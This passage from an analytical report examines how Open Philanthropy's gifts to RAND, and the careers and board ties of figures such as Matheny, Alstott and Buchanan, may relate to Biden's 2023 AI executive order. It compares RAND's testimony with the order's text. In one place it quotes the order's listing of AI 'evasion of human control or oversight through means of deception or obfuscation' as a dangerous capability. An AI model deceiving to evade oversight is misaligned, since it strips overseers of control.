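The gifts were small relative to RAND's total revenue. Cause IQ's *RAND Corporation (RAND)*, which uses RAND's tax filings, puts that revenue at $467.2 million in the year to September 2023. The two gifts total $16 million, or 3.4 per cent of that, but the October award fell in RAND's next financial year. The April gift alone was about 1.2 per cent.

They look larger when measured in people. RAND spent $413 million that year and had 2,296 employees, or about $180,000 for each. At that rate:

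- the April 2023 gift would pay for about 31 people for a year;
- both 2023 gifts together would pay for about 89;
- the August 2024 gift to the Technology and Security Policy Center would pay for about 33.

The average is rough because it includes buildings and subcontracts, and AI specialists may cost more than other staff. Even so, a team of 30 could do a great deal of AI policy research, and few think tanks had that many people working on the subject in 2023. The gifts may therefore have paid for a large share of RAND's AI policy work while making up a small share of its total budget. RAND has not published a budget for its AI policy work, so the gifts could have covered a fifth of it or most of it.

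Open Philanthropy was one of RAND's largest private donors, but it supplied less than the four-fifths of RAND's private money that tax data can suggest. According to Grantable, Good Ventures provided 79 per cent of the $50 million that RAND received from other nonprofits between 2020 and 2024. But Grantable's list of leading funders omits the Gates Foundation, for which Cause IQ found a single grant of $3.6 million. RAND (2023) thanked Gates, Arnold Ventures, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Wallace Foundation, alongside Open Philanthropy, for contributions of at least $5 million each.

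By late 2024, RAND's AI work also had other funders besides Open Philanthropy. The Audacious Project, a funding scheme run from the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a project RAND runs with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. About $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That leaves about $21 million, presumably for RAND's part, which is more than Open Philanthropy's two gifts of 2023 combined. RAND's *Canary* also mentions RAND's discretionary research funds in its account of the project's funding. Money given to Matheny for no fixed project can thus end up supporting a specific one without the donor being named.

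### The timing of the gifts and the order

In July 2023, the White House said that it was already developing an executive order. The gifts fit around that work as follows.

| Gift | Position relative to the order | Could it have paid for drafting help? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | About six months before the signing | Yes |
| October 2023 | The month of the signing | Very little, unless RAND spent in anticipation |
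| April 2024 to September 2025 | Between five months and almost two years after the signing | No |

The April gift came in plenty of time to pay for work on the executive order. RAND thanked Open Philanthropy as a major contributor on 18 May, so the money had at least been promised by then. Matheny still had to launch the training programme and the research fund, and recruiting fellows takes months, but he could have used the fund at once to pay people who already worked at RAND. By the summer, some of them could have been advising the White House at Open Philanthropy's expense.

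If Matheny was already recommending a measure when he testified to the Senate in March, he did not get the idea from receiving the April gift, although he may have known that a gift was coming.

The October gift is much less likely to have funded RAND's work on the order. Even if Open Philanthropy awarded it on the first of the month, only 29 days remained before the signing, and the departments and the government's lawyers had to review the text before then. Staff hired with the money could hardly have started soon enough to affect the order. RAND could, however, have spent its own money earlier if it was confident that a gift was coming. Donors and recipients normally talk before an award, and a large institution can afford to wait a few months for a payment.

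The payment dates are also slightly uncertain. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* covers July 2022 to June 2023. April and October 2023 therefore fall in different tax years, yet Grantable lists both payments under 2023. Grantable may have used calendar years. If it didn't, Good Ventures paid one of the gifts months before or after its award date. If Good Ventures paid the $10.5 million October gift by June, that gift would be as plausible a source of drafting money as the April one. The award dates are the better guide for now, but they don't establish when the money was paid.

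The later gifts came too late to support the drafting of the order, but they could have supported advice on carrying it out, since Commerce was still working on its permanent reporting rule in 2024. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support in April 2024, it did not mention the order and repeated its praise for Matheny's earlier career. It gave $2.5 million, less than half the amount of the April 2023 gift. The smaller amount may be a sign that the gift was not a reward for RAND's part in the order, though Open Philanthropy gave another $11 million that summer.

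### Who paid for the hours?

Suppose a RAND researcher spent three days in August 2023 commenting on a draft of section 4.2. Her salary for those days could have come from Matheny's new research fund, a federal contract that allows for short-term advice, an older donation, or the general funds that RAND keeps for research it starts itself. Open Philanthropy's records would look the same in every case, because it recorded a payment to RAND and not each employee's work.

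Even if a timesheet showed that the three days were charged to a federal contract, Open Philanthropy's gift might have supported the work indirectly, by paying for a fellow who took over the researcher's other work and freed her to advise the White House. If the days were instead charged to the research fund, RAND might still have found the money elsewhere without the gift, since three days of one person's time would cost a few thousand dollars, a small sum for an institution of its size.

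Open Philanthropy's staff concluded of the Vermont report that the state would have got a cheaper one without their involvement. They published no similar estimate of how RAND's advice to the White House would have differed without the 2023 gifts. The gifts seem more likely to have affected how many AI specialists Matheny could employ than whether RAND could afford to advise the White House.

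## What career and board records show about the people involved

RAND probably did not need Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to be heard at the White House. Matheny had led technology and national security policy at the White House until June 2022, sixteen months before Biden signed the order. Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, had worked on the same subjects at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, who worked closely on the order's text, had joined the government when Matheny hired him from CSET. Critics say these careers, and several overlapping board seats, could have let Open Philanthropy influence the order without giving RAND any instructions.

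### Matheny's path to RAND

As a student in Chicago, Matheny hoped to become an architect, but he turned to public health after reading in a World Bank report that about 2.5 million people a year were dying of vaccine-preventable diseases. Several years later, he was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had made polio virus in a test tube, and he thought someone would eventually rebuild smallpox. He emailed Andrew Marshall, the director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, who introduced him to national security work, according to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022). The polio experiment dates from 2002, so Matheny was worried about man-made catastrophe more than a decade before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority.

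Most of his later jobs were in government. The RAND profile and *Jason Matheny Biography*, his official profile as a congressional witness in 2023, give this sequence:

- Early career: he worked for two universities, Princeton and Oxford, as well as the World Bank, the Center for Biosecurity and the Applied Physics Laboratory.
- IARPA: he joined the intelligence research agency to work on detecting biological weapons, later ran its Office of Anticipating Surprise, and became its director in 2015.
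- 2018: Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.
- 2019: he founded CSET at Georgetown.
- March 2021 to June 2022: he worked at the White House, as deputy assistant to the president, as a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and as the National Security Council's coordinator for technology, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland.
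- 5 July 2022: he became RAND's sixth chief executive.

Open Philanthropy's money first played a part in Matheny's career at CSET. It gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, about six times its 2023 gifts to RAND, and was almost the only funder, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET gave Matheny a staff and a public platform just before he joined the White House. But he had already run an intelligence agency and been appointed to a congressional commission, which might have been enough to get him a senior post there without CSET.

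RAND's search committee considered nearly 200 people. Michael Leiter, the chair of RAND's board, said that Matheny's "vision, intellectual leadership, research experience, and innovative mindset" had set him apart, and praised his respect for RAND's rigour, but did not mention AI. The committee had asked staff, clients, grantmakers and donors what kind of leader RAND needed, but Leiter named none of them. As far as the grant records show, Good Ventures was then only a small past donor, so there is little reason to think it had much influence.

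That August, Matheny said his three priorities were making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's term for the shrinking role of facts in public life. As an example of a technological danger, he said that someone could synthesise a new virus for $100,000, while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion to develop, and that nobody knew how to close that gap. He hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction", even by a minute fraction of a per cent.

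He raised these concerns eight months before Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND, so the gift did not cause them. They may well have been part of the reason for the gift. He also wanted RAND to study China's military and economic plans, climate change, ageing, and Americans whom the economy had left behind, a much wider agenda than the one Open Philanthropy was funding.

### Alstott's path to RAND

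Alstott's career followed a similar path to Matheny's. He took a doctorate at Cambridge on complex networks, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the World Bank, and became a programme manager at IARPA, where he worked on subjects including AI, biosecurity and technology forecasting, according to his Aspen Security Forum biography. He then held two White House posts. On the National Security Council's staff he was director for technology and national security, the field Matheny coordinated. At the Office of Science and Technology Policy he was an assistant director, covering competition and risks in technology. The titles suggest that he worked under Matheny, but his published biographies give no dates for either post.

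Alstott had joined RAND by 19 September 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Open Philanthropy's April 2023 gift could have helped to pay for his arrival only if he came after it, or if RAND hired him in anticipation of it. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, later cited the testimony and called Alstott director of the centre. If Alstott already had that title at the hearing, the centre was running before Open Philanthropy's October gift, and almost a year before the first gift that named it.

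By April 2025, according to SCAI, Alstott also held a RAND professorship in policy analysis while running a National Science Foundation programme on forecasting technology and getting better returns from research spending. In *How Facts Matter for Tech Policymaking*, Schneider introduced him as "the fairy godfather of D.C. AI policy" and discussed with him how tables of facts about chips and energy change decisions at the White House and the Pentagon. This compliment from a friendly interviewer suggests that officials listened to Alstott, but it proves little about the order.

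### Seats at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Horizon Institute

People at RAND and Open Philanthropy also had positions at two of the companies most likely to have to report under the order.

| Person | Main role | Other position | Dates of the other position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Announced September 2023; left December 2023 |
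| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND | Board or advisory board of the Horizon Institute | On the board in September 2024, according to Cruz |
| Tasha McCauley | Adjunct researcher at RAND | Director of OpenAI | Until November 2023 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Grantmaker at Open Philanthropy | Director of Anthropic | Until May 2024 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main funder of Open Philanthropy, with Cari Tuna | Investor in Anthropic | From 2021; moved his stake to a charity in 2025 |

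Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would eventually choose most of its board. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic named Matheny as one of five initial trustees, whom its board chose after a year of searching and interviews. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, and Anthropic must notify it of certain major changes to the business. Trustees can also ask the company for information and must consult it on some key matters, as Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

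Matheny had little time to use these powers. Anthropic announced the trust's first known appointee to the board, Jay Kreps, in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, about five months after Matheny left. Stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might have no real power over stockholders and complained that Anthropic had not published the terms.

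Matheny was an Anthropic trustee on the day Biden signed the order, and he was probably under consideration for the post while the White House was developing the order. If Anthropic was right that its trustees were financially disinterested, he did not stand to profit from rules that favoured the company. He could still have been inclined to trust its view of what those rules should be, because he had agreed to help oversee the company.

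Anthropic later stated that Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Politico reported on RAND's part in the order that same month, but Anthropic gave no exact date for his departure, so it is unclear which came first. The departure attracted so little notice that readers were still passing on the news in comments under Stein-Perlman's article the following spring. In September 2024, about nine months after Matheny left, Cruz wrote to him as though he were still a trustee, citing only Anthropic's original announcement. Matheny had, however, been a trustee while the White House was finishing the order, which was the period that mattered most to Cruz's argument.

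Cruz also named McCauley, an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023. She too held both positions when Biden signed the order. But many adjuncts work for an institution only occasionally, and Cruz offered no evidence that McCauley had advised on the order.

He did not mention Muehlhauser, whose two roles were more directly connected to the funding. Muehlhauser was a director of Anthropic when he recommended Open Philanthropy's April 2024 gift to RAND, and almost certainly when he recommended the two gifts in 2023. An AI company's director was helping to choose which think tank would get millions of dollars for work on AI policy. When he left the board in May 2024, Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said the board seat conflicted with that work and with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

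According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first fundraising round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. In 2025 he moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He therefore still owned it when Open Philanthropy made the 2023 gifts and when Biden signed the order.

Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies. Such protection would have made Moskovitz's stake more valuable. The reporting requirements seem too light to have protected those companies much, because the paperwork would have cost little compared with a training run above the threshold. The order did not require a licence, which would have been a more serious barrier to new competitors. The transfer ended Moskovitz's chance of personal profit, though his charity will still have more to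 give away if Anthropic does well.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start and Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET. Cruz wrote that Matheny sat on Horizon's board, while the Examiner reported that he had been on the advisory board "at one point". Cruz's version would give Matheny much more responsibility for what Horizon does, because a governing board can usually replace an organisation's management, while an advisory board can only give advice.

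Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to the organisation funding them. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the host offices direct the fellows' work. Some of its fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Examiner found fellows who had worked on export controls, including one at the Commerce Department bureau that later surveyed AI companies under the order. It did not report that any fellow had worked on the order's text.

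### How Buchanan came to the White House

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits. A loan can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The borrowed person either takes a temporary federal appointment or stays on the home employer's payroll while working for the agency. The agency and the employer negotiate whether the agency repays all, part or none of the salary. Someone on loan must follow the main federal conflict-of-interest laws, which restrict work on matters that affect an official's own finances or those of an outside employer, but don't prevent an official from holding the same opinions as that employer.

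Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024), three legal scholars at Stanford, describe these staff loans as a response to a severe shortage of experts in government, especially in science and technology. A researcher may be willing to spend two years in Washington if she can keep her university job, and the agency avoids a slow federal hiring process.

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They showed that Matheny, while at the White House, had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan to help develop the administration's AI policies. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who directed CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

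The government therefore paid for Buchanan's work under this arrangement, though the money went through a university whose centre depended on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had helped support his work at CSET, but according to these documents it did not subsidise his White House job.

Other loans under the Act have relied partly on private money, with technology executives helping to fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). That summer Cruz asked four agencies whether they had used such loans to carry out the AI order. He was suspicious because the White House claimed to have completed every action the order required by April, yet had hired only 150 people for AI roles, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He worried that borrowed staff would shape policy to suit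 their organisations' funders, and named Moskovitz. This concern is strongest when an outside donor pays the salary, but it applies to some extent even when the government pays, because a person on loan may expect to return to an employer that relies on the donor.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had strictly followed the law and government ethics requirements, and that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Nothing in the documents contradicts his account of whom he answered to, and Matheny had been gone for about a year by the time the White House was developing the order. But Buchanan could still have asked former colleagues for advice. An official with a technical question is likely to call someone he already trusts, and Matheny, who had hired Buchanan, was by then running RAND.

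The Examiner also suggested that Buchanan had promoted policies that Anthropic supported. Its main example was his part in restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In 2025, Anthropic sent the Trump administration a letter urging it to continue those restrictions. Buchanan had already left the White House, so the letter is evidence that he and the company agreed on chips, but not that he was acting for the company or its investor.

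### Choosing people and directing them

Matheny told Schneider that hiring and promotion were among a leader's most important decisions. He quoted the saying "personnel is policy", meaning that most projects succeed or fail because of the people working on them. His critics could use the same saying to describe Open Philanthropy's method, since a donor who funds people already worried about catastrophe from AI does not have to tell them what to recommend.

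RAND's hiring could extend that effect. Matheny said that interviewers for some jobs on long-term issues ask candidates how they think about compassion towards future generations. Concern for future generations is common among effective altruists who worry about AI, and a candidate who thought it overblown might do badly in the interview or never apply. But Matheny also said that most RAND researchers choose their own projects, and he had concluded from IARPA's forecasting experiments that more diverse teams get better results.

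Defenders can reply that donors to every cause support people they agree with, and that this does not make the recipients less sincere. The Examiner largely conceded this in its article on Buchanan, noting that a think tank's donors do not necessarily dictate what its staff believe. It also reported that some critics think backing like-minded people still gives wealthy donors' preferences a larger place in policy debates.

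These positions are compatible. Suppose ten specialists disagree about whether companies should report large training runs, and a donor pays the three who favour reporting to work on the question full time. None of the ten has changed their mind, but an official looking for advice is now more likely to reach one of the three and get a well-prepared answer in favour of reporting.

In a field with many funders, one donor's choice of people tends to be balanced by another's. In 2016, Karnofsky found almost no large private funders working on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023, AI companies could pay for their own lobbyists, but few foundations were spending on the scale of Open Philanthropy. Its choice of people therefore probably mattered more than the same choice would have in health or education policy.

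The strongest evidence for this kind of influence comes from CSET, which Matheny founded and where Buchanan worked. Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of the centre, and both men went from there to the White House. Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND could have given Matheny more staff to offer the White House, but he already had contacts there when the gifts were made.

These records do not show that Open Philanthropy told anyone what to recommend. Matheny testified to the Senate in March 2023, the month before the first gift, so readers can compare that testimony with RAND's later advice to see whether the advice changed.

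## RAND's proposals to Congress compared with the text of the order

Biden's order covers most of the subjects that RAND's witnesses raised in Congress in 2023, but it usually requires less of companies than the witnesses proposed. It omits one of the six recommendations Jeff Alstott made on 19 September and turns most of the others into reports or guidance, although Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that the order "captures all six". Matheny's testimony of 22 June is a closer match, because he asked mainly for reports and suggested the same training threshold of 10^26 operations. But other people were proposing similar measures that summer, and a paper by researchers outside RAND contains wording closer to the order than anything in RAND's testimony.

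### How RAND's advice changed from March to September

Matheny testified to the Senate homeland security committee on 8 March 2023, the month before Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he made eight suggestions, most of them general and none with thresholds. He wanted officials to consider a regulatory framework for AI, and to treat the hardware behind it as critical infrastructure. The government might then track where the hardware went and what people used it for. He also asked for more spending on biosecurity, short federal appointments for private-sector experts, and watermarks to help detect machine-written text.

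By 22 June he had become much more specific. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his testimony to the House science committee, Matheny proposed that companies should have to report:

- computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips;
- training runs of more than 10^26 operations;
- trained models with more than 100 billion parameters.

He offered these figures as examples. He also wanted the government to require, as a condition of federal contracts, that cloud companies check every customer's identity before the customer trained a large model and that AI developers protect large models from theft. His other proposals were risk assessments before training, red-team tests before release, more resources for NIST, prize competitions, and long-term research. One research project would build controls into AI chips to prevent anyone from developing a large model without safeguards.

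Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, went further. It proposed compulsory security for the largest models and independent assessments that could lead the government to hold a model back. Alstott compared these assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. According to a footnote, the testimony builds on Matheny's, such as the one in June. Alstott described himself as a senior information scientist and did not mention the Technology and Security Policy Center, so Cruz's later description of him as its director does not show that the centre was already running.

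Matheny and Alstott both said that the opinions were their own and not RAND's. The distinction matters little in practice for Matheny, because he ran RAND and decided how to spend the gifts.

RAND's advice became more demanding after Open Philanthropy's first gift, but other events could also explain the change. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, six days after Matheny's first testimony, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May. By summer, members of Congress were asking witnesses for concrete proposals. Matheny had already raised AI-designed biological weapons and the tracking of hardware before the gift, so his main concerns did not come from it.

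### Alstott's six recommendations

Several of Alstott's recommendations contain more than one proposal, so the table splits them. The right-hand column compares each proposal with the order's text in the Federal Register.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips | Required reports on clusters about ten times as large | Adopted, with a higher threshold |
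| 1. Adequate cybersecurity for those clusters | Set no security requirement for clusters | Absent |
| 1. Customer checks on anyone running a very large computation | Told Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies | Weakened |
| 2. Compulsory security for models above 10^26 operations | Required developers to report the security they had | Weakened |
| 3. Independent assessment before and during training, and before release | Required developers to report the results of red-team tests | Weakened |
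| 3. Power to hold back unsafe models | Gave no such power | Absent |
| 4. A safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems | Created no general safe harbour | Absent |
| 5. Customer checks by gene synthesis services and makers of synthesis machines | Put customer screening into a framework, enforced through research funding | Weakened |
| 6. Screening of genetic fragments longer than 50 base pairs | Put sequence screening into the same framework, without a length | Weakened |

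The order addressed five of the six subjects in the table but adopted none of RAND's six recommendations in full. Reporting of large computing clusters is the only proposal it adopted as the same kind of requirement.

Cruz's letter does not make this comparison. In a footnote, he tells the reader to compare Alstott's testimony with the order, but he cites the whole order rather than particular sections. If "captures" means only that the order deals with the same subject, Cruz was right about five of the six proposals. The exception is the safe harbour, which would let companies and officials tell one another about flaws in AI systems without the disclosure being used against them. Alstott did not specify which legal risks it would remove. The closest provision is in section 8, which told the health department to set up a programme for recording clinical errors caused by AI. That programme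 covered only health care and did not protect an AI developer that wanted to warn a rival about a dangerous flaw.

Even on the five shared subjects, the proposals and the order differ much more than "captures" suggests. Alstott's second recommendation would have put a company with poor security in violation of the rules, but the order allowed such a company to comply by describing its security to the Commerce Department.

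The third recommendation is even further from the order. Alstott wanted an assessment from outside the company at each major stage of development, and said that the government could hold back a model until its developer had fixed any problems. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked him at the hearing about reducing the risks, he said officials could give a model "a green light or a red light", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). The order did not give officials that power and left the decision to release a model with its developer. It did tell the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models, and the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing those that could help with biological or nuclear weapons. These were early steps towards the kind of assessment Alstott wanted.

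The order came closer on gene synthesis. Alstott wanted a secure, continuously updated screening system. The order called for the "ongoing identification" of dangerous sequences and for security controls on the databases that list them. It set no minimum length for the sequences to be screened, but the framework that the White House published in April 2024 set one of 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026. Alstott also proposed checks on buyers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it. The order has no explicit counterpart to these checks, although its funding rule mentions manufacturers as well as suppliers.

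### Why the order was weaker

Alstott was advising Congress, which can create new legal powers. At the hearing, he told Senator Mitt Romney that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that no part of the government had clear authority to stop someone who was about to release an AI system that would predictably kill millions of people. Congress would have to grant that authority, and he suggested giving it to a new independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy, or the Commerce Department, in particular its Bureau of Industry and Security.

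Biden could not fill that gap with an executive order. The powers he relied on let him demand reports from developers, regulate dealings with foreign customers, and attach conditions to research grants, and the limits of those powers explain most of the weakened entries in the table. A safe harbour from antitrust law or private lawsuits would also have needed Congress.

Judging by the testimony, RAND's preferred rules would have restricted AI companies much more than Biden's did. This suggests that the White House did not simply copy RAND's proposals, but it does not show that the White House rejected RAND's advice. A RAND researcher who helped with an executive order would presumably have suggested things that a president can do, and might have proposed reporting as the best available substitute for the stronger rules Alstott described in public.

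### The cluster thresholds in chips

Matheny and Alstott expressed their thresholds in numbers of chips, while the order used operations per second. The comparison of the three thresholds below assumes, as before, that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in training.

| Source | Number of chips | Theoretical capacity (operations a second) | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
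|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, June | 1,000 | 10^18 | About 8 years |
| Alstott, September | 10,000 | 10^19 | 289 days |
| The order, October | 100,000 | 10^20 | 29 days |

The order's threshold is about 10 times Alstott's and 100 times Matheny's. These ratios depend on which chip is used, and neither man specified one. At Nvidia's higher advertised speed for the H100, they would be about 5 and 50. With the A100, an older Nvidia chip that many companies still used in 2023, they would be about 32 and 320.

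Alstott's two thresholds were consistent, because 10,000 chips was roughly the smallest cluster that could train a 10^26-operation model in less than a year. Matheny's cluster threshold was much lower than his training threshold implied. A cluster at that threshold would have needed eight years to train a model of that size, so many owners would have had to report clusters that could not realistically train one. The order set its cluster threshold much higher and covered only clusters that could train such a model in about a month.

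Matheny's threshold of 100 billion parameters would also have covered much smaller projects. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters but took only about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, about 300 times fewer than the order's threshold of 10^26. A company that built a similar model in 2023 would have had to report it under Matheny's proposal but not under the order.

If RAND supplied the order's cluster threshold, its staff settled in private on a much higher figure than the one Alstott gave in public six weeks before the signing. It is at least as likely that someone else chose the number, or that a department or company objected to a lower one. The change of unit from chips to operations per second was probably an improvement, because chips get faster and a threshold of 10,000 chips would correspond to more computing power each year.

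### The closer match in June

Cruz would have had a better case if he had cited Matheny's June testimony. Matheny asked for reports on computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Four months later, the order required reports on clusters, training activities and who held a finished model's weights. Both the testimony and the order used the same training threshold, and both called for companies to tell the government what they were doing without having to ask permission.

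Matheny also wanted NIST to keep developing its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The order directed NIST to write a companion guide for generative AI but could not provide the extra money Matheny wanted.

The order still differs substantially from Matheny's proposals. He wanted customer checks to cover Americans as well as foreigners and to be imposed through federal contracts, whereas the order covered only foreigners and relied on regulations based on emergency powers. The order also added a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, which does not appear in any of the three testimonies.

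### Other possible origins of the 10^26 threshold

Two weeks after Matheny's June testimony, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the same figure. The paper proposed standards for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its 24 authors worked at places including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. None listed RAND as an affiliation.

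Their appendix on legal definitions twice uses 10^26 operations as an example threshold. A regulator could treat any general model above it as potentially dangerous, or could exempt every model below it so that small companies and universities would know the rules did not apply to them. The authors estimated that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. Besides the usual arguments for and against computing thresholds, they pointed out that anyone who can afford such a run can probably afford to comply. They also worried that someone could take a freely available model just below the threshold and train it further. They made no definite recommendation.

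Matheny's testimony came out before the paper, but he may not have been the first to think of the figure. A draft of the paper had been discussed at a workshop, so the figure may have been circulating among researchers before either document appeared.

Several people could also have reached 10^26 independently. Alstott described it as several times more than any earlier AI system had used, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25. That made 10^26 an obvious round number for anyone who wanted to exempt existing models but cover the next generation, though there were alternatives. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023) suggested starting at the level of models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, so that the rules would cover them too, and the European Union later chose 10^25 for its AI Act. The shared figure makes it likely that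 the White House had some contact with this group of researchers, directly or through their publications, but it does not show that the contact was with RAND in particular.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard that has emerged for extra scrutiny. By then legislators and researchers could copy the figure from the order, so its later popularity is weak evidence of how common it was in mid-2023.

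The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is better evidence of borrowing than the number. Anderljung and colleagues listed "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" as one example of a dangerous ability. The order has "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Both documents also mention non-experts designing and synthesising biological or chemical weapons, and both describe a general model as one trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision. The paper quotes that last description from a 2021 report by Stanford researchers.

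Whoever drafted the definition probably had the paper, or a closely related text, to hand, because people seldom put "means of deception" and "obfuscation" in the same sentence independently. A matching round number would be weaker evidence, since people often arrive at the same one independently. Neither the phrase nor the term "dual-use foundation model" appears in any of the three RAND testimonies. A RAND researcher could still have passed the wording on, as could anyone else who had read the paper.

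Even if the definition originated outside RAND, it may still have come from Open Philanthropy's network. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where the paper's first author worked, had received Open Philanthropy grants. Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser were among 34 people thanked in the paper for feedback, a list that also included academics and employees of AI companies. The paper weakens the case that RAND wrote the definition, but it supports the broader complaint that Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for much of the expertise available to officials.

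### Muehlhauser's list

On 17 April 2023, the same month as the first gift, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* on Open Philanthropy's website. He had recommended the gift, so his list is the closest thing to a public record of what the funder's side wanted from AI policy. Muehlhauser (2023) stressed that the opinions were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, where he was an unpaid director without shares, and said that none of the ideas were original to him.

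His list overlaps with Alstott's first four recommendations:

- Clusters: Muehlhauser wanted the government to track advanced chips and require a licence for large clusters. Alstott wanted owners to report them.
- Security: both wanted strict protection for the most advanced models, including during training.
- Testing: both wanted someone independent of the developer to assess a model. Muehlhauser also wanted a licence for developing one.
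- Sharing problems: Muehlhauser proposed a narrow antitrust safe harbour for work on safety and security, while Alstott's safe harbour was for sharing information.

Muehlhauser also suggested security features inside chips, which resemble the chip controls in Matheny's June testimony. But his list does not cover gene synthesis, the subject of Alstott's last two recommendations, or mention 10^26 operations. The only amount of computing he suggested, for export controls, was what $1 billion could buy. At the prices Anderljung and colleagues used, that would be somewhere around 10^27 operations.

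Independent assessment and the safe harbour are the provisions most likely to reflect Open Philanthropy's influence on RAND's advice. Matheny's March testimony included neither, Muehlhauser favoured both in April, and Alstott recommended both in September. This sequence is weak evidence of influence, though, because Muehlhauser was collecting ideas that other specialists already held, and Alstott could have got them from those specialists.

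Neither provision reached the order in the form they wanted, as the order has no safe harbour and no independent assessor. Its reporting rules for computing clusters and its biosecurity measures cover subjects Matheny had raised before the first gift. The texts therefore contain no clear case of a measure that Muehlhauser wanted, RAND took up only after the gift, and Biden then adopted. Security for large models comes closest, but Matheny had already asked in March for security requirements for the AI systems the government buys and develops.

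### What the White House could have found elsewhere

By July, the White House had its own text, a set of voluntary commitments from seven companies. The companies agreed to test their models for much the same dangers that the order later listed in its interim reporting rule, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments.

Much of section 4.2 looks like a way to check on those commitments. The companies had said they would test their models and guard the weights, and the order required developers of the largest models to report how they had done so. White House staff could have written that part from the commitments without RAND's help. The commitments covered models more powerful than those already available but set no computing threshold, so the drafters still had to find one.

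The other witnesses on 19 September also made proposals similar to parts of the order. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had worked on AI at the Pentagon. His written statement, *Advanced Technology* (Allen, 2023), recommended licences for the most advanced models and know-your-customer rules for the cloud companies that support them. At the hearing he also suggested requiring makers of deepfake software to leave traces that would reveal a forgery, and helping DNA suppliers recognise dangerous sequences that were not on any list. The order does not include licences, but it does include rules on cloud customers, work on labelling synthetic media, and a process for identifying new sequences of concern.

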